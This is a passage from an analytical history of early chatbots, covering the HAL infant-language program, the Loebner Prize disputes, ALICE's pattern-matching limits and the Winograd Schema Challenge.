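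She credited HAL with a passive vocabulary of about 60 words, meaning words it could respond to but did not produce itself, because it responded relevantly to a trainer whose messages contained at least 60 words. That count may reflect the trainer's vocabulary more than HAL's. When the trainer typed "give me the ball", HAL answered "ball", and when she typed "Give bunny the ball", it answered "bunny". A program that just echoed one familiar noun from each message would have produced the same replies. There was no ball to hand over, so nobody could check whether HAL had understood the request.

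The psycholinguist's explanation of one error shows how easy it was to read too much into the transcript. When the trainer asked HAL to say "book", it typed "block". The psycholinguist explained that the two words begin with the same consonant and that a child might barely hear the "l" in "block". But HAL received letters, not sounds, so spelling is a better explanation. "Block" was one of HAL's ten words and "book" was not. Five of the ten began with "b", and of those, "block" shares the most letters with "book".

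Treister-Goren and Hutchens reported this themselves, and found it interesting that she explained HAL's errors in biological terms even though she knew it was a program. But they also called her "unsuspecting" and did not say when she found out. If she knew from the start, HAL did not fool her. Even if she found out later, this was not a Turing test, because she had only read a transcript, and nobody had asked her to pick out the machine or let her question it.

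Artificial Intelligence NV could have run a better experiment by mixing HAL's transcripts with those of real toddlers and asking several specialists to tell them apart. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby had done a similar test with PARRY, his program that imitated a paranoid patient. Hutchens noted in 1996 that psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling PARRY's transcripts from those of real patients. Even if HAL had done well, the result would have needed careful interpretation. Hutchens attributed PARRY's success to the fact that paranoid patients are often unresponsive and say things that do not follow from what came before. Infants do much the same, and people forgive them for it more readily.

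In publicity that reached reporters in March 2001, the company made the grander claim that HAL had passed an "Infant Turing Test", in which a user would be unable to tell whether the other party was a human or a computer. By September, Chen was reporting that HAL had "fooled experts into believing it was a human", but the paper describes only one expert, who was not a user. The multiple press reports did not amount to independent confirmation either, because Wired ran almost the same text as Megan Goldin's story in The Tribune (2001), an Indian newspaper.

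### "Monkeys eat bananas"

HAL's next milestone was to speak like an 18-month-old. Children at that age begin to combine words but leave out most of the grammar. Treister-Goren and Hutchens published an extract in which HAL and its trainer prepare for a trip to the park. When the trainer asks where daddy is, HAL answers "daddy gone". When the trainer says they can go to the park, it answers "take car byebye", and when the trainer suggests packing a bag, it answers "ball now park". Chen reported that a language expert had examined transcripts from this stage too and found everything one would expect of a normal 18-month-old.

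The researchers were proudest of a line near the end. When the trainer said they could take some bananas, HAL replied, "monkeys eat bananas". HAL had picked up the phrase in an earlier conversation about a visit to the zoo, and the researchers called its reuse "a remarkable landmark". The reply suits the occasion, but MegaHAL could do something similar with Roentgen and the X-rays by finding a stored sequence that shared a word with the user's message. The extract does not show whether HAL was doing anything more.

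Some of HAL's other replies made less sense. When the trainer said that they needed something to eat, HAL typed "bananastory? night now". It may have run two familiar chunks together, since "bananas" ends with the letter that begins "story", and the trainer had often read HAL bedtime stories. She repeated her remark, and HAL typed "bananas". Later she asked whether it wanted to take a book, and it answered "juice mommy". A stranger might have asked about the book again, but the trainer kept the conversation going by treating the answer as a request and saying that they would take some juice as well.

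Treister-Goren and Hutchens defended such generosity. They admitted that reading "take car byebye" as a proposal to drive to the park might seem far-fetched, but argued that people interpret one another in the same way and owe a computer the same courtesy. This is reasonable when teaching a child or a machine, but it is a poor way to measure what the machine can do because it invites the ELIZA effect.

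Some readers doubted that HAL resembled a child at all. In a message to an online discussion group, *RE: Israeli Baby Computer Learning to Be an Adult*, Newstrom (2001) objected that children do not produce random non sequiturs. They play games and have imaginary friends, so what sounds like nonsense to an adult may have a purpose.

In *Re: Turing Test question*, an email to a science reporter, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2001) objected to the test itself. He insisted that there is only one Turing test, which requires a machine to do everything a person can do, for a lifetime if necessary. He said there is no infant version, just as there is no worm or monkey version. He also thought that HAL needed a robot body. A child connects the word "ball" with things it can see and hold, whereas HAL could connect it only with other strings of characters. Harnad calls this the symbol grounding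 problem. He added that 18-month-olds "are not that good at letter-writing anyway". Even so, he considered HAL newsworthy as an early "toy" model, because researchers would have to model simpler abilities before they could build a machine that passes the full test.

### What became of HAL

Techdirt's *Hal Lives! But Talks Like A Baby* (March 2001) reported that the company hoped to reach a five-year-old's level of conversation soon, but admitted that HAL was not intelligent. Jack Dunietz, the company's president, told Chen that by 2010 computers like HAL would talk naturally with people, run telephone switchboards and plan schedules.

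In a post that Newstrom quoted, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, put HAL's chance of passing the Turing test within ten years at zero unless the company adopted a completely new theory. He suspected that HAL's babbling was "every bit as dumb" as it looked and would not develop into anything more complex. He was guessing as an outsider, and in Yudkowsky (2001), *Re: Israeli Baby Computer Learning to Be an Adult*, he complained that the company had not published its theory. He also conceded there that talented people sometimes build something real from an unworkable theory.

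Hutchens left the company in 2001, but the project continued. Dunietz described its progress in a June 2010 article for the Israeli magazine *Galileo*, titled *What does the computer say?* in an English translation that spells his name "Donitz". He wrote that the company had developed five generations of the program and put all of them on its website. Tens of thousands of people had talked to them. Some users had adopted a personal copy and spent hundreds of hours teaching it, and the most advanced copies had histories of hundreds of thousands of sentences.

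HAL had not yet learned to converse like an adult. Donitz wrote that "we are only at the beginning of the road" and announced a new venture to put the technology on smartphones, whose owners would teach them to talk. He claimed that an early prototype had passed Turing's test in 2000, in the sense that quite a few users had chatted with it for five minutes without suspecting it was a machine. But those users were not looking for one, and his own researchers wrote in 2001 that no program had passed an unrestricted test.

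The article's sample lesson uses a simpler method than the one the company described in 2001. The user types a sentence and, if the reply is unsuitable, types "wrong" followed by a better reply. One instructor introduced himself as Reuven and taught HAL to greet him by name. He then said that his name was Shimon, but HAL still greeted him as Reuven. After a second correction, HAL correctly greeted someone called Yaki on the first try. Donitz explained that the program had extracted the rule that, for any X, it should answer "my name is X" with a greeting to X.

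In ALICE, a botmaster would write that rule as a category with the pattern `MY NAME IS *`. HAL worked it out from two corrections, so its teachers did not need to know about patterns or wildcards. But Wallace could have typed the same rule in a minute, and this was the lesson that HAL's founder chose to show the public after ten years of development.

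## The dispute over the Loebner Prize

HAL's makers compared their program with small children because no program came close to passing for an adult. Chatbot writers could still attempt this in the Loebner Prize contest, which ALICE won three times. Many AI researchers thought winning it meant very little. Their objections go back to the first contest in 1991, several years before ALICE went online.

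### Why Loebner wanted a contest

Hugh Loebner had a doctorate in sociology and ran a company that made brass rails, rope barriers and disco floors, according to Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003). In *why a loebner prize*, he recalled planning to write a conversational program, then realizing that even if it could pass the Turing test, he would have nowhere to prove it. That gave him the idea of a contest.

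Loebner mentioned the idea for the contest in 1985 to an old friend, the psychologist Robert Epstein, who tells the story in *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009). Epstein later set up the contest through the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, a research institute he directed in Massachusetts. Loebner pledged $100,000 for the first program to pass an unrestricted test.

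Loebner mainly wanted to develop the Turing test itself. Philosophers and AI researchers had discussed it for decades, but as far as he knew nobody had formally tried it, and he thought a real contest would raise questions they had missed. He also wanted to advance AI, because he hoped that machines would one day do all the work and leave everyone unemployed. A regular contest would measure the state of the art, and seeing a primitive program win would encourage others to enter.

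He therefore insisted that the contest take place every year and that the best entry always receive a prize, so that contestants competed with one another and not with "someone's idea of the perfect program". He also intended the prize as a social experiment. He had read about chaos theory and guessed that, after so many years of talk about the test, a small push from one person might set off a great deal of activity.

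Epstein expected that a program that passed an unrestricted test would give people access to nearly all knowledge through ordinary conversation. He called such machines "a sentient companion" to the human race and asked whether they should vote and pay taxes.

### How the 1991 contest worked

Epstein and a committee spent almost two years planning the first contest. The historian of science I. Bernard Cohen chaired the committee for the first year, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett then took over. Weizenbaum, ELIZA's author, was a member. They slowly realized that Turing's paper did not specify how many verdicts a machine would need or what result would count as a pass. To that extent, Loebner was right that running the test would raise new questions.

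The committee rejected Turing's arrangement of one machine against one person, since a program might do well only because its human rival was unusually dull. Instead, each judge would talk through about ten terminals in turn, some connected to programs and the rest to confederates, the people with whom the judges would compare the programs. The judges would know only that there were at least two of each.

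Each judge ranked the terminals from least to most human-like, then drew a line across the ranking between those they thought were programs and those they thought were people. The program with the highest median rank won the prize. The line didn't affect the prize, but it recorded which programs each judge had mistaken for people and which people for programs. Under Epstein's rule, a program would pass if its median rank equaled or exceeded that of a human confederate. If there were several confederates, it would need to match only the least convincing one.

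The committee believed that no program had a chance in open conversation, and Epstein wrote that "we took great pains to protect the computers". The judges had to stick to the topic assigned to each terminal and respond as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". The committee recruited the judges through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little more than typing skills, and it excluded anyone with expertise in computing. Referees watched both the judges and the confederates.

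The Computer Museum in Boston hosted the contest on November 8, 1991. The museum had boasted of more than 130 requests for application materials, but Epstein told Discover (1992) that few programs were submitted beyond the six the committee accepted. Equipment failures removed two of the four confederates from the contest, leaving six programs and two people.

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist and one of the referees, said the organizers also shortened the conversations from about 15 minutes to about seven so that reporters could meet their deadlines. Epstein recalled that the judges changed terminals about every 13 minutes, and both figures could be right if the changeovers were slow. Either way, the judges had little time. In one published extract, a judge made only four remarks to the winning program in nearly six minutes because it often took more than a minute to reply.

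Most of the programs did badly. A judge asked the one that specialized in dry martinis what gin is made of, and it said it wasn't sure. Its last two replies in the extract were both "I REALLY CAN'T SAY. OH WELL." The winner was PC Therapist, which was written by Joseph Weintraub and descended from ELIZA. He had entered it under the topic "whimsical conversation". When Discover later congratulated the program, it repeated the congratulations word for word and asked why the interviewer was concerned about its big win.

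The two confederates nevertheless ranked above every program overall, but some judges drew the line between people and programs in the wrong place. Five of the ten judges took Weintraub's program for a person. Two made the same mistake with a program that discussed romantic relationships, and one with a program that imitated a second-grader. Three judges took Cynthia Clay, a confederate who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one reasoned that no human could know so much about the subject. Clay also quoted long passages, and her replies appeared on the screen all at once.

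One program fooled half the panel, as newspapers reported, but across all six programs the judges mistook a computer for a person in only eight of 60 verdicts, or 13%. They mistook the two people for computers at about the same rate, in three of 20 verdicts.

The equipment failure may have caused some of the mistakes. The judges knew that at least two terminals had people behind them, and after the failure exactly two did, so a judge who called Clay a computer had to call a program human to reach two. Shieber thought this might explain one or two of the eight mistakes, and Epstein agreed that it could have forced two at most.

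The audience, which followed the conversations on large screens, did much better. Of the 77 people who returned a form, 61 called Weintraub's program a computer and only five called it human. Unlike the judges, however, audience members could talk to one another.

### Shieber's objections

In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994) accepted for the sake of argument that Turing's original test would work, but said the committee had removed the part that made it work.

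As Shieber explained Turing's reasoning, people show their intelligence in conversation, so a machine whose conversation is indistinguishable from a person's must be intelligent too. The argument depends on the interrogator being free to raise any topic, because almost any human ability can come up in conversation. A program that talks only about martinis might manage with a long list of remarks about them, and its success would reveal nothing about its other abilities.

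Shieber also thought that limiting the topic, rather than the task, was the wrong way to make the problem easier. A program can handle a task in plain English, such as withdrawing money from a bank account, without being able to chat about finance. He compared the committee's rule to asking Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the 19th century, for a machine that multiplied only even numbers, which would have been no easier to build.

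The referees could not agree on where a topic ended. When they discussed what a judge might ask about Washington, DC, they tried allowing anything a person might say to a stranger on a plane. "Are there any zoos in Washington?" seemed fine, but "Are there many marmosets in Washington?" seemed odd. A question about marmosets in the Washington zoo sounded natural, but one referee thought it was no longer strictly about the city. During the contest, a judge asked Clay why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". The question worried the referees, but Clay answered "His brooding" and went back to Shakespeare.

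The ban on trickery protected the programs as well. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program would repeat it later, and asking the same question several times. The rules forbade both. Dennett himself had warned in 1985 that restrictions on the judges' questions often lead people to overestimate a program badly.

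Weintraub had also chosen his topic well. "Whimsical conversation" is a style more than a subject, so judges could attribute an irrelevant reply to whimsy and give the program full credit when a reply happened to fit. Epstein thought the program won partly because it imitated human typing, with its pauses and corrections, and partly because people expect a jester to talk nonsense. Shieber thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding the loophole, and called the strategy "PARRY's finesse" after Kenneth Colby's simulated paranoid patient.

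PARRY was more elaborate than ELIZA. Hutchens explained that one part of it analyzed the interviewer's sentence, and another used rules to assess the state of the interview and choose a response. PARRY kept track of the conversation and its simulated mood, and its answers changed if the interviewer made it angry. It could also introduce new subjects. In one interview it complained that people got on its nerves, and when the doctor asked to hear more, it brought up a bookie who hadn't paid.

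However, PARRY may have fooled psychiatrists mainly because paranoid patients are often evasive, not because of this machinery. Weizenbaum made this point with a parody, announcing a model of infantile autism that never responded and could therefore run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

Shieber's broadest objection was that the prize would not help AI even with better rules. His example of a good prize was the one for human-powered flight that the industrialist Henry Kremer established in 1959, offering £5,000 for an aircraft that could fly a half-mile figure-eight course. A team led by Paul MacCready won it in 1977.

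Shieber gave two reasons for its success. The prize had the clear purpose of drawing people into a field where nobody was actively working. The task was also just beyond the technology of the day, since engineers already understood the necessary aerodynamics, physiology and materials. By contrast, nobody ever won a Paris newspaper's earlier prize for a human-powered flight to Versailles and back, which was offered when one meter was enough to win another contest.

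Shieber then imagined a prize founded in 1492, in Leonardo da Vinci's time, for the highest human-powered flight of the year. The first winner attaches big springs to his shoes. A year is too short to invent the airfoil (the wing shape that produces lift), so for the next contest everyone else builds bigger springs. After 25 years, the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress in human-powered flight.

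After the 1991 contest, Epstein told the audience that AI had made little progress in the 25 years since ELIZA. Shieber answered that it had made plenty, but in basic research that would not yet help anyone win a yearly contest.

Shieber commented that "bigger springs had prevailed" in the second contest, held in December 1992. According to Epstein, the committee had tried to favor programs with clear subjects. But the number of programs fell from six to three, and Weintraub won again with the same strategy, this time under the topic "men vs. women".

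He suggested that Loebner should instead reward important discoveries, with experts awarding the prize only when a discovery deserved it, much as the Nobel committees do. He had come to believe that any test easy enough for the programs of the day would reward tricks. In a series of government-sponsored tests of language processing, for example, entrants had moved toward spotting keywords and filling in templates. This makes Loebner look less foolish, because professional researchers had run into the same problem with carefully designed tests.

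### Loebner's reply

Loebner answered that a yearly contest was just what people needed to work toward long-term goals, because there would always be another prize the next year. He also defended trying to fly with springs. A serious early attempt, he wrote, might have taught people about stress and strain sooner and led them to build better coaches. Mozart, who complained of a sore backside after riding to Vienna in 1781, would have benefited. Loebner admitted that his prize might not be the most direct path to AI, but he expected it to prove useful in unpredictable ways.

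The first answer misses the point, because a yearly contest leaves time for long-term research but pays nothing for it until the result can beat the latest springs. The second answer is harder to dismiss, because research does often produce useful results in unexpected places. But this is true of almost any project, so it gives no reason to choose this one.

Loebner made a stronger case when he defended the contest as a study of the Turing test. He pointed out that the title of Shieber's own paper referred to "lessons" from it. Shieber had also mocked a remark, attributed to Loebner in Computerworld, that nobody was doing anything about AI. Loebner complained that the magazine had misquoted him and said he had been talking about the Turing test.

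By then the committee wanted new rules. Dennett explained the plan in Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003), comparing it to the compulsory figures that skaters once had to perform before their free skate. Each chatbot would first face plain exercises, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or finding the unstated premise in an argument. Only those that did well would go on to entertain the public. ALICE would probably have struggled, because it fills in the most recent name it has stored under "he".

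Loebner rejected the plan, and Dennett and the rest of the committee resigned. Dennett told Salon that no serious laboratory would enter its work in a contest that a hobbyist could win with a simple program. He compared it to entering a Ferrari in a race to the bottom of a mountain that the first car to drive over the cliff would win.

Salon's writer sided with Loebner and argued that his real offense was showing, year after year, how far AI researchers had fallen short of their promises. The researchers had promised too much, but that has no bearing on whether the contest was a good test. Loebner himself told the magazine that the quality of the entries was "gruesome", and he had not read the previous year's transcripts.

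Loebner's favorite critic was Marvin Minsky. In a message to an online newsgroup, Minsky called the contest an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign" and offered $100 to anyone who could get Loebner to stop it. Loebner replied that the contest would end as soon as someone won the grand prize, so Minsky would be morally bound to pay the winner the $100. Loebner therefore declared Minsky a co-sponsor.

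### HeX, written in a month

In 1996, Jason Hutchens tried to win the contest to show that something was wrong with it. Weintraub had spent five years on his program, and another regular contestant had been writing similar ones for 15 years. Hutchens gave himself one month, February, to write his program, HeX.

He prepared by reading the transcripts of all the earlier contests, and found that the biggest giveaway was when a program repeated itself word for word, as the martini program had done in 1991. He also noticed that long replies seemed more human than short ones. Another contestant had observed that judges disliked "I don't know" and were more comfortable with a remark unrelated to the question.

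HeX dealt with the judge's message one sentence at a time. It tried the following methods in order until one of them produced a reply:

1. It looked for keywords and searched its database for a ready-made reply that it had not yet used.
2. It checked for common tricks, such as arithmetic problems and nonsense words, and answered with a joke.
3. It called MegaHAL, Hutchens's babbling program, and used the result if it met certain conditions, such as containing at least two keywords.
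4. It fitted the judge's own words into one of hundreds of templates. "What is a glooble?" might get the answer "I don't know what a glooble is".
5. It accused the judge of bad grammar or something similar.
6. It called MegaHAL again and accepted whatever came out.

HeX also occasionally changed the subject to one its database covered, and it made a joke if the judge typed nothing. Because of his finding about repetition, Hutchens programmed HeX to print gibberish rather than repeat itself if it had used up all its jokes and complaints.

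Hutchens based HeX's personality on his own, so HeX came from Perth in Western Australia and complained about the cold in New York. He reported that it fooled several PhD students who knew it was a program, but he gave no details.

Internet Underground's *Invasion of the Internet Imposters* (1996) reported that HeX won the April contest but not the grand prize. A lecture slide from the University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize* also names Hutchens as the programmer of that year's winner.

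One month is a slight understatement, because Hutchens had already written MegaHAL, the most complicated part of HeX. But the result still supports Shieber's claim that the yearly prize rewarded tricks. Hutchens had studied what gave earlier programs away and hid those signs in HeX, which helped it in the contest without improving its understanding. HeX did not pass for human, however, so its win discredits the yearly prize for the best program, not the test for the $100,000 prize.

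### What the unrestricted format changed

The organizers kept the topic rule through the fourth contest, in 1994. Education Week (1994) described referees walking around the room at the third contest while the judges stuck to subjects such as pets, cooking and bad marriage. The organizers dropped the rule in 1995, and judges could then talk about anything, ask trick questions and type gibberish.

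Hutchens wrote that the programs did considerably worse than before. But all of that year's judges worked in the computer industry, mostly as journalists, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from the new format and how much from judges who knew what to look for.

The change answered Shieber's objections about the topic and about trickery. It also removed most of the protection that "whimsical conversation" had given a program, since a judge could now demand a straight answer. Later critics sometimes overlooked this. In a letter to The New Atlantis' *Correspondence*, Loebner objected to an article by Mark Halpern that had used the 1991 contest as its main example. In another letter, to Salon, Loebner (2003) called the old restriction a "horrible rule" and challenged his critics to say how the contest now differed from the test Turing had described.

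Hutchens had already named some differences. He thought the conversations might be too short for a judge to reach a confident decision. The judges could also watch each message appear as the other party typed it, so programmers had to imitate typing speed, pauses and spelling mistakes, although Turing wanted the verdict to depend on words alone. Longer conversations and a screen that showed only finished messages would have solved both problems. Shieber's complaint about springs would have remained, because Loebner still gave a prize every year to the best program, however bad it was.

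Harnad, who wanted a machine to do everything a person can do, for a lifetime, thought the principle itself was wrong. He told a reporter in 2001 that the Turing test is not a game or a trick. Loebner wrote to Harnad that he had tried to make the contest as "pure" a Turing test as possible, and asked what flaws remained. Harnad answered "So what?" and said that plenty of things fool 70% of people.

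Loebner agreed that typed conversation was not enough. He had argued for including robotics while the committee still existed, and after it resigned he announced that a program would have to handle sound and pictures as well as text to win the grand prize. The new requirement brought the contest closer to the test Harnad wanted, but it moved the grand prize even further beyond the technology of the day. Hutchens complained that the change removed the main incentive to enter.

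## Why ALICE and HAL failed in ordinary conversation

The Loebner Prize contest produced transcripts of ALICE talking to people who were trying to expose it as a program. A University of Miami course handout reproduces two conversations from the 2001 contest, which ALICE won. In one, the judge asks, "What is weather like outside today?" and ALICE answers, "Ah. Are you using Netscape or Explorer?" ALICE's rules are public and simple, so readers can often work out what probably produced such a reply.

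### Matching words instead of meanings

ALICE cannot detect that two sentences mean the same thing, so a botmaster has to write a pattern for each wording, or a rule that turns one wording into another. The judge who asked about the weather left out "the", which alone could have kept the question from matching a pattern for the usual wording. ALICE then fell back on a default reply, which would explain why its answer was about browsers.

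The next two exchanges went better. When the judge typed "Neither", ALICE asked which alternative browser the judge liked, evidently because a botmaster had expected that answer. The judge said that perhaps ALICE could suggest one, and it replied, "You seem uncertain. I could but let's get back to that later." ALICE probably responded to "Perhaps" separately, as it does with "Yes", and then to the rest of the sentence.

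ALICE also sometimes recognized the subject of a question without answering it. When the same judge asked why it had entered the Loebner Prize, it explained what the Loebner Prize is. Three years later another judge, a Buddhist, asked what ALICE thought of Buddhism and got an encyclopedia definition. Shah (2006), in *A.L.I.C.E*, compared ALICE's conversations at that contest with those of the human confederates and found that ALICE hardly ever gave an opinion or revealed anything about itself.

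Wildcards let one pattern cover many wordings, but they also match sentences the botmaster didn't anticipate. Wilcox and Wilcox (2011), in *Suzette, the Most Human Computer*, use the example of "I love you". As with ELIZA's keyword "mother", finding the phrase anywhere in a sentence takes four patterns. Allowing for extra words in between, as in "I really love you", brings the total to 12. Those looser patterns also match "What I hate most is the way people love you."

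Bruce Wilcox, a games programmer, had already complained about this waste in *Beyond AIML* (Wilcox, 2008). He reported that about 9,000 of ALICE's 40,000 public categories only rewrote the input. ALICE had separate categories for "I am Jack", "I am Jake", "I am James" and "I am Jane", and about 1,000 patterns just removed an adverb from the start of a sentence. He estimated that ALICE would have fewer than 5,000 rules without the redundancy. His estimate is rough, and he was promoting his own language, but anyone could check his examples in ALICE's files.

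### Losing the thread

The second judge in the 2001 handout said they were very well, and ALICE replied, "Yikes!" The judge asked whether ALICE was surprised, and it said, "A little." When the judge asked why, ALICE answered, "'A little'? Why?"

ALICE had stored its last sentence and could repeat it, but it could not explain why it had expressed surprise, because "Yikes!" was a stock reply. A person can usually defend an odd remark because something led to it. At the 2004 contest, a human confederate told a judge that he was having a great time "in this land of the absurd", a phrase that Shah thought made him sound like a machine. When the judge asked what was absurd about it, the confederate explained that this was an unusual way to earn money on a Sunday afternoon.

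The 2001 judge then asked whether ALICE could do arithmetic. It said that arithmetic was "not among my strongest traits". Two messages later, the judge objected that ALICE had just called arithmetic its strongest trait. A person would have corrected the misquotation, but ALICE asked, "I said that? Is that your opinion?" Its answer about arithmetic was no longer its last sentence, so it had nothing to check the judge's claim against.

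To use even one stored fact in answering a follow-up question, ALICE needs a category that tells it to look that fact up. Suppose a visitor asks "Who is Aristotle?" and then "Who taught him?" ALICE's category for Aristotle stores his name under "he", so the program has the name it needs. But if no botmaster has written a pattern that fits `WHO TAUGHT HIM`, the search backs up to the root and ends at the single star. ALICE may then reply with "What's your favorite movie?" without using the stored name.

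A botmaster could fix this with three additions:

1. A category for `WHO TAUGHT HIM` inserts the stored name and sends `WHO TAUGHT ARISTOTLE` back to the start.
2. A category for `WHO TAUGHT ARISTOTLE` answers "Plato".
3. The same category stores "Plato" under "he", in case the visitor asks the question again about Plato.

Without the third addition, a visitor who repeats the question "Who taught him?" will be told that Plato taught Plato, or at least get the answer "Plato" again. Even with it, the botmaster has to write a category for Plato's teacher and separate patterns for "Did he study under anyone?"

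ALICE's "topic" tag could have kept a conversation on one subject, but it was awkward to use. Wilcox and Wilcox found that only 55 of the 41,000 rules in ALICE's 2005 version belonged to topics. Most topics had a single rule that accepted any input and asked a random question. A visitor who claimed to be an accountant would get one question after another about accountancy, whatever the answers were, with no apparent way to change the subject.

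Wallace had defended this design by saying that, in his experience with ALICE, casual conversation is mostly stateless. Wilcox and Wilcox replied that ALICE is stateless, "so humans get no choice". People soon stop referring to earlier remarks if the other party can't follow them, so records of conversations with ALICE will make talk look more stateless than it is. As a counterexample, they gave a casual exchange in which a man says he loves ice cream, is asked "What do you like the least?" and answers "Strawberry". Neither the question nor the answer makes sense without what came before.

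### No inference

Bhargava, a student at the University of Maryland, told ALICE her date of birth, but it could not work out her age, so she had to tell it that too. ALICE could store both facts but had no general way to derive one from the other.

Wallace complained that contest judges asked riddles, such as which room of her house Mary is in if she is mowing the lawn. He said such questions would put off most people in a chat room, and he was probably right. But ordinary conversation requires the same kind of inference, though less obviously. If a friend says her flight lands at midnight, you infer that she isn't free for dinner that evening.

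Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thought AI needed a test of this ability that a program could not pass by dodging the question. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) uses a sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase "because it's too big". The question is which object is too big, and the answer is the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small" in both the sentence and the question, the answer becomes the suitcase.

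Such a pair of sentences is called a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who used a similar pair in 1972. The two sentences differ by a word or two, and that change switches which noun the pronoun refers to. A test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that always picks the nearest noun, or the first one, will be right half the time on average. The test's designers also tried to exclude sentences that word associations would give away. One such sentence said that a racecar passed a school bus because it was going so fast. They rejected it because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

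Levesque and his colleagues objected that the Turing test forces a machine to lie, because an interrogator can ask how tall it is or what its parents are like. They added that free conversation lets a program evade questions, and noted that the Loebner transcripts were full of puns, jokes and emotional outbursts but had few direct answers. Two people may also judge the same transcript differently. A Winograd schema, by contrast, has one right answer that anyone can mark, and a program gets no credit for changing the subject.

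ALICE's method is badly suited to this. A pattern with a wildcard in place of "big" would give the same answer for "small", so the botmaster would need a separate category for each version of each sentence. The main difficulty is that a new test would use new sentences, which those categories would not match.

It was hard for other programs too. The best score at the 2016 contest was 58%, by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China, according to the organizers' web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (New York University). The organizers awarded no prizes and canceled the second round. *Commonsense Knowledge Enhanced Embeddings for Solving Pronoun Disambiguation Problems* (2016), which describes Liu's system, lists three other scores, from 31.7% to 48.3%.

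Language models then solved the problem within about three years. A model can attempt the trophy question by replacing "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) describes a 2018 system as the first to beat chance, with a score of 57.1% on the original collection of 285 sentences. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) reported scores of 72.5% from May 2019 and 90.1% from that November, both on the first 273 sentences. The most successful systems had learned from very large amounts of text and then trained further on similar pronoun questions.

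The test's designers had not expected programs to beat it this way, since they had argued that a huge collection of text would probably not help much. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who had written about the ELIZA effect, warned Davis, one of the designers, that engineers would find brute-force techniques for this one kind of problem and learn nothing about understanding. Davis and Morgenstern, another designer, conceded in the 2022 paper they co-wrote that Hofstadter and other skeptics had been right. A high score did not show that a program had general common sense.

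A possible alternative to Hofstadter's view is that text contains more information about trophies and suitcases than the designers assumed, so the models had picked up some of the knowledge the test was meant to measure. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

### How quickly small gaps add up

Wallace estimated that about 40,000 replies would let ALICE respond to 95% of what people typed. Suppose, generously, that all of those responses were fitting ones. If each reply has a 95% chance of fitting and the chances are independent, the probability of 20 good replies in a row is

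0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

So nearly two-thirds of conversations would contain at least one misfire within 20 exchanges, the average length of a conversation with ALICE by about 2002. Only 13% would reach 40 exchanges without one.

To have a 90% chance of replying fittingly 20 times in a row, ALICE would need a fitting reply 99.5% of the time. In the earlier example, where visitors type a million different remarks whose frequencies follow Zipf's law exactly, a botmaster would have to write replies to about 930,000 of them to reach that rate.

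Misfires are not really independent, since one often leads to another. A visitor who gets a strange answer asks what it meant, and ALICE is bad at explaining its answers. A visitor with an unusual interest keeps typing things that nobody has written replies for. If misfires cluster like this, more than 36% of conversations might have none, but the rest would go wrong repeatedly.

Contest judges were also harder to satisfy than the public. ALICE sent 145 messages to the four judges in 2004, so a 5% failure rate would mean about seven bad ones. But at least three of its first eight messages to the first judge were poor. When the judge asked how it had got there that day, ALICE said that it had learned everything it needed to know from its instructor. When he asked why it didn't answer his question first, it replied, "I answer a lot of silly questions." It later ignored a question about what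 it did for a living. These messages are a tiny sample of what a suspicious person could provoke, but their success rate was far below 95%.

Wallace believed there was not much left to cover, because people say so few different things. His counts implied about a billion possible 20-word sentences, far fewer than Steven Pinker's estimate of 10^20. But even a billion is more than 20,000 times the number of categories in ALICE, so its rules would have to generalize very well.

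That billion depends on Wallace's finding that a first word has just under two different successors on average. The average is misleading because it counts every first word equally, however often people use it. Suppose that 40 common first words, such as "I" and "you", each have 50 different successors in the records, and the other 1,960 have one each. The average is 1.98, close to Wallace's figure. But if the 40 common words begin 80% of all sentences, a typical sentence begins with a word that has 50 possible successors. Wallace noted that "I" and "you" have many successors.

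Even if people had ten choices for every word, any limited record would also show the number of choices falling with each later word, as Wallace's did. Ten choices for each of seven words produce ten million openings. A record of a million sentences can't contain most of them, and nearly all of those it does contain will appear only once. The record then shows only one next word after each of these, which makes the speaker look completely predictable.

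### More rules and more records

Botmasters tried to remedy this by writing more rules, but programs with more rules did not always do better in competition. *Winning the Loebner's* (Wilcox, 2014) compares several programs that had competed for the Loebner Prize. ALICE had grown to about 130,000 rules but had not reached the final since 2010. Mitsuku, which also used AIML, had about 220,000 and won in 2013. Yet Wilcox and his wife Sue had won twice with programs of about 16,000 rules. Their newest program, Rose, came third in 2013 and still had only about 11,000 rules the following year.

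ALICE tripled in size without becoming a better contestant than a program with an eighth as many rules. This doesn't show that size is irrelevant. Wilcox thought that the number of rules was part of what made a chatbot good, though Mitsuku's makers had also spent years testing and polishing it. Rule counts are also hard to compare, because a rule in one language may do as much as ten in another. The qualifying round mostly asked factual questions that suited the Wilcoxes' software, so reaching the final was little evidence of conversational ability.

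The Wilcoxes wrote their chatbots in ChatScript, a language that Bruce Wilcox designed to fix the faults he saw in AIML. A ChatScript pattern can match a few important words, in any order, without accounting for the rest of the sentence. ChatScript also reduces "walked" and "walking" to "walk" before comparing them with a pattern. An author can define a concept, which is a list of related words such as kinds of meat, and use it in a pattern as though it were one word. In AIML, the author may need a separate rule for each word on the list.

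ChatScript also does more to keep a conversation coherent. Chatbot writers group its rules into topics with their own keywords, and the program can look for a reply in the current topic before trying others. Each topic includes remarks that the chatbot can make when it has nothing to react to. The program normally deletes a rule after using it, which prevents repetition. Wilcox contrasted this with ALICE, which said that its eye was off when asked whether it had seen *Star Wars*, and then gave the same answer about *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*.

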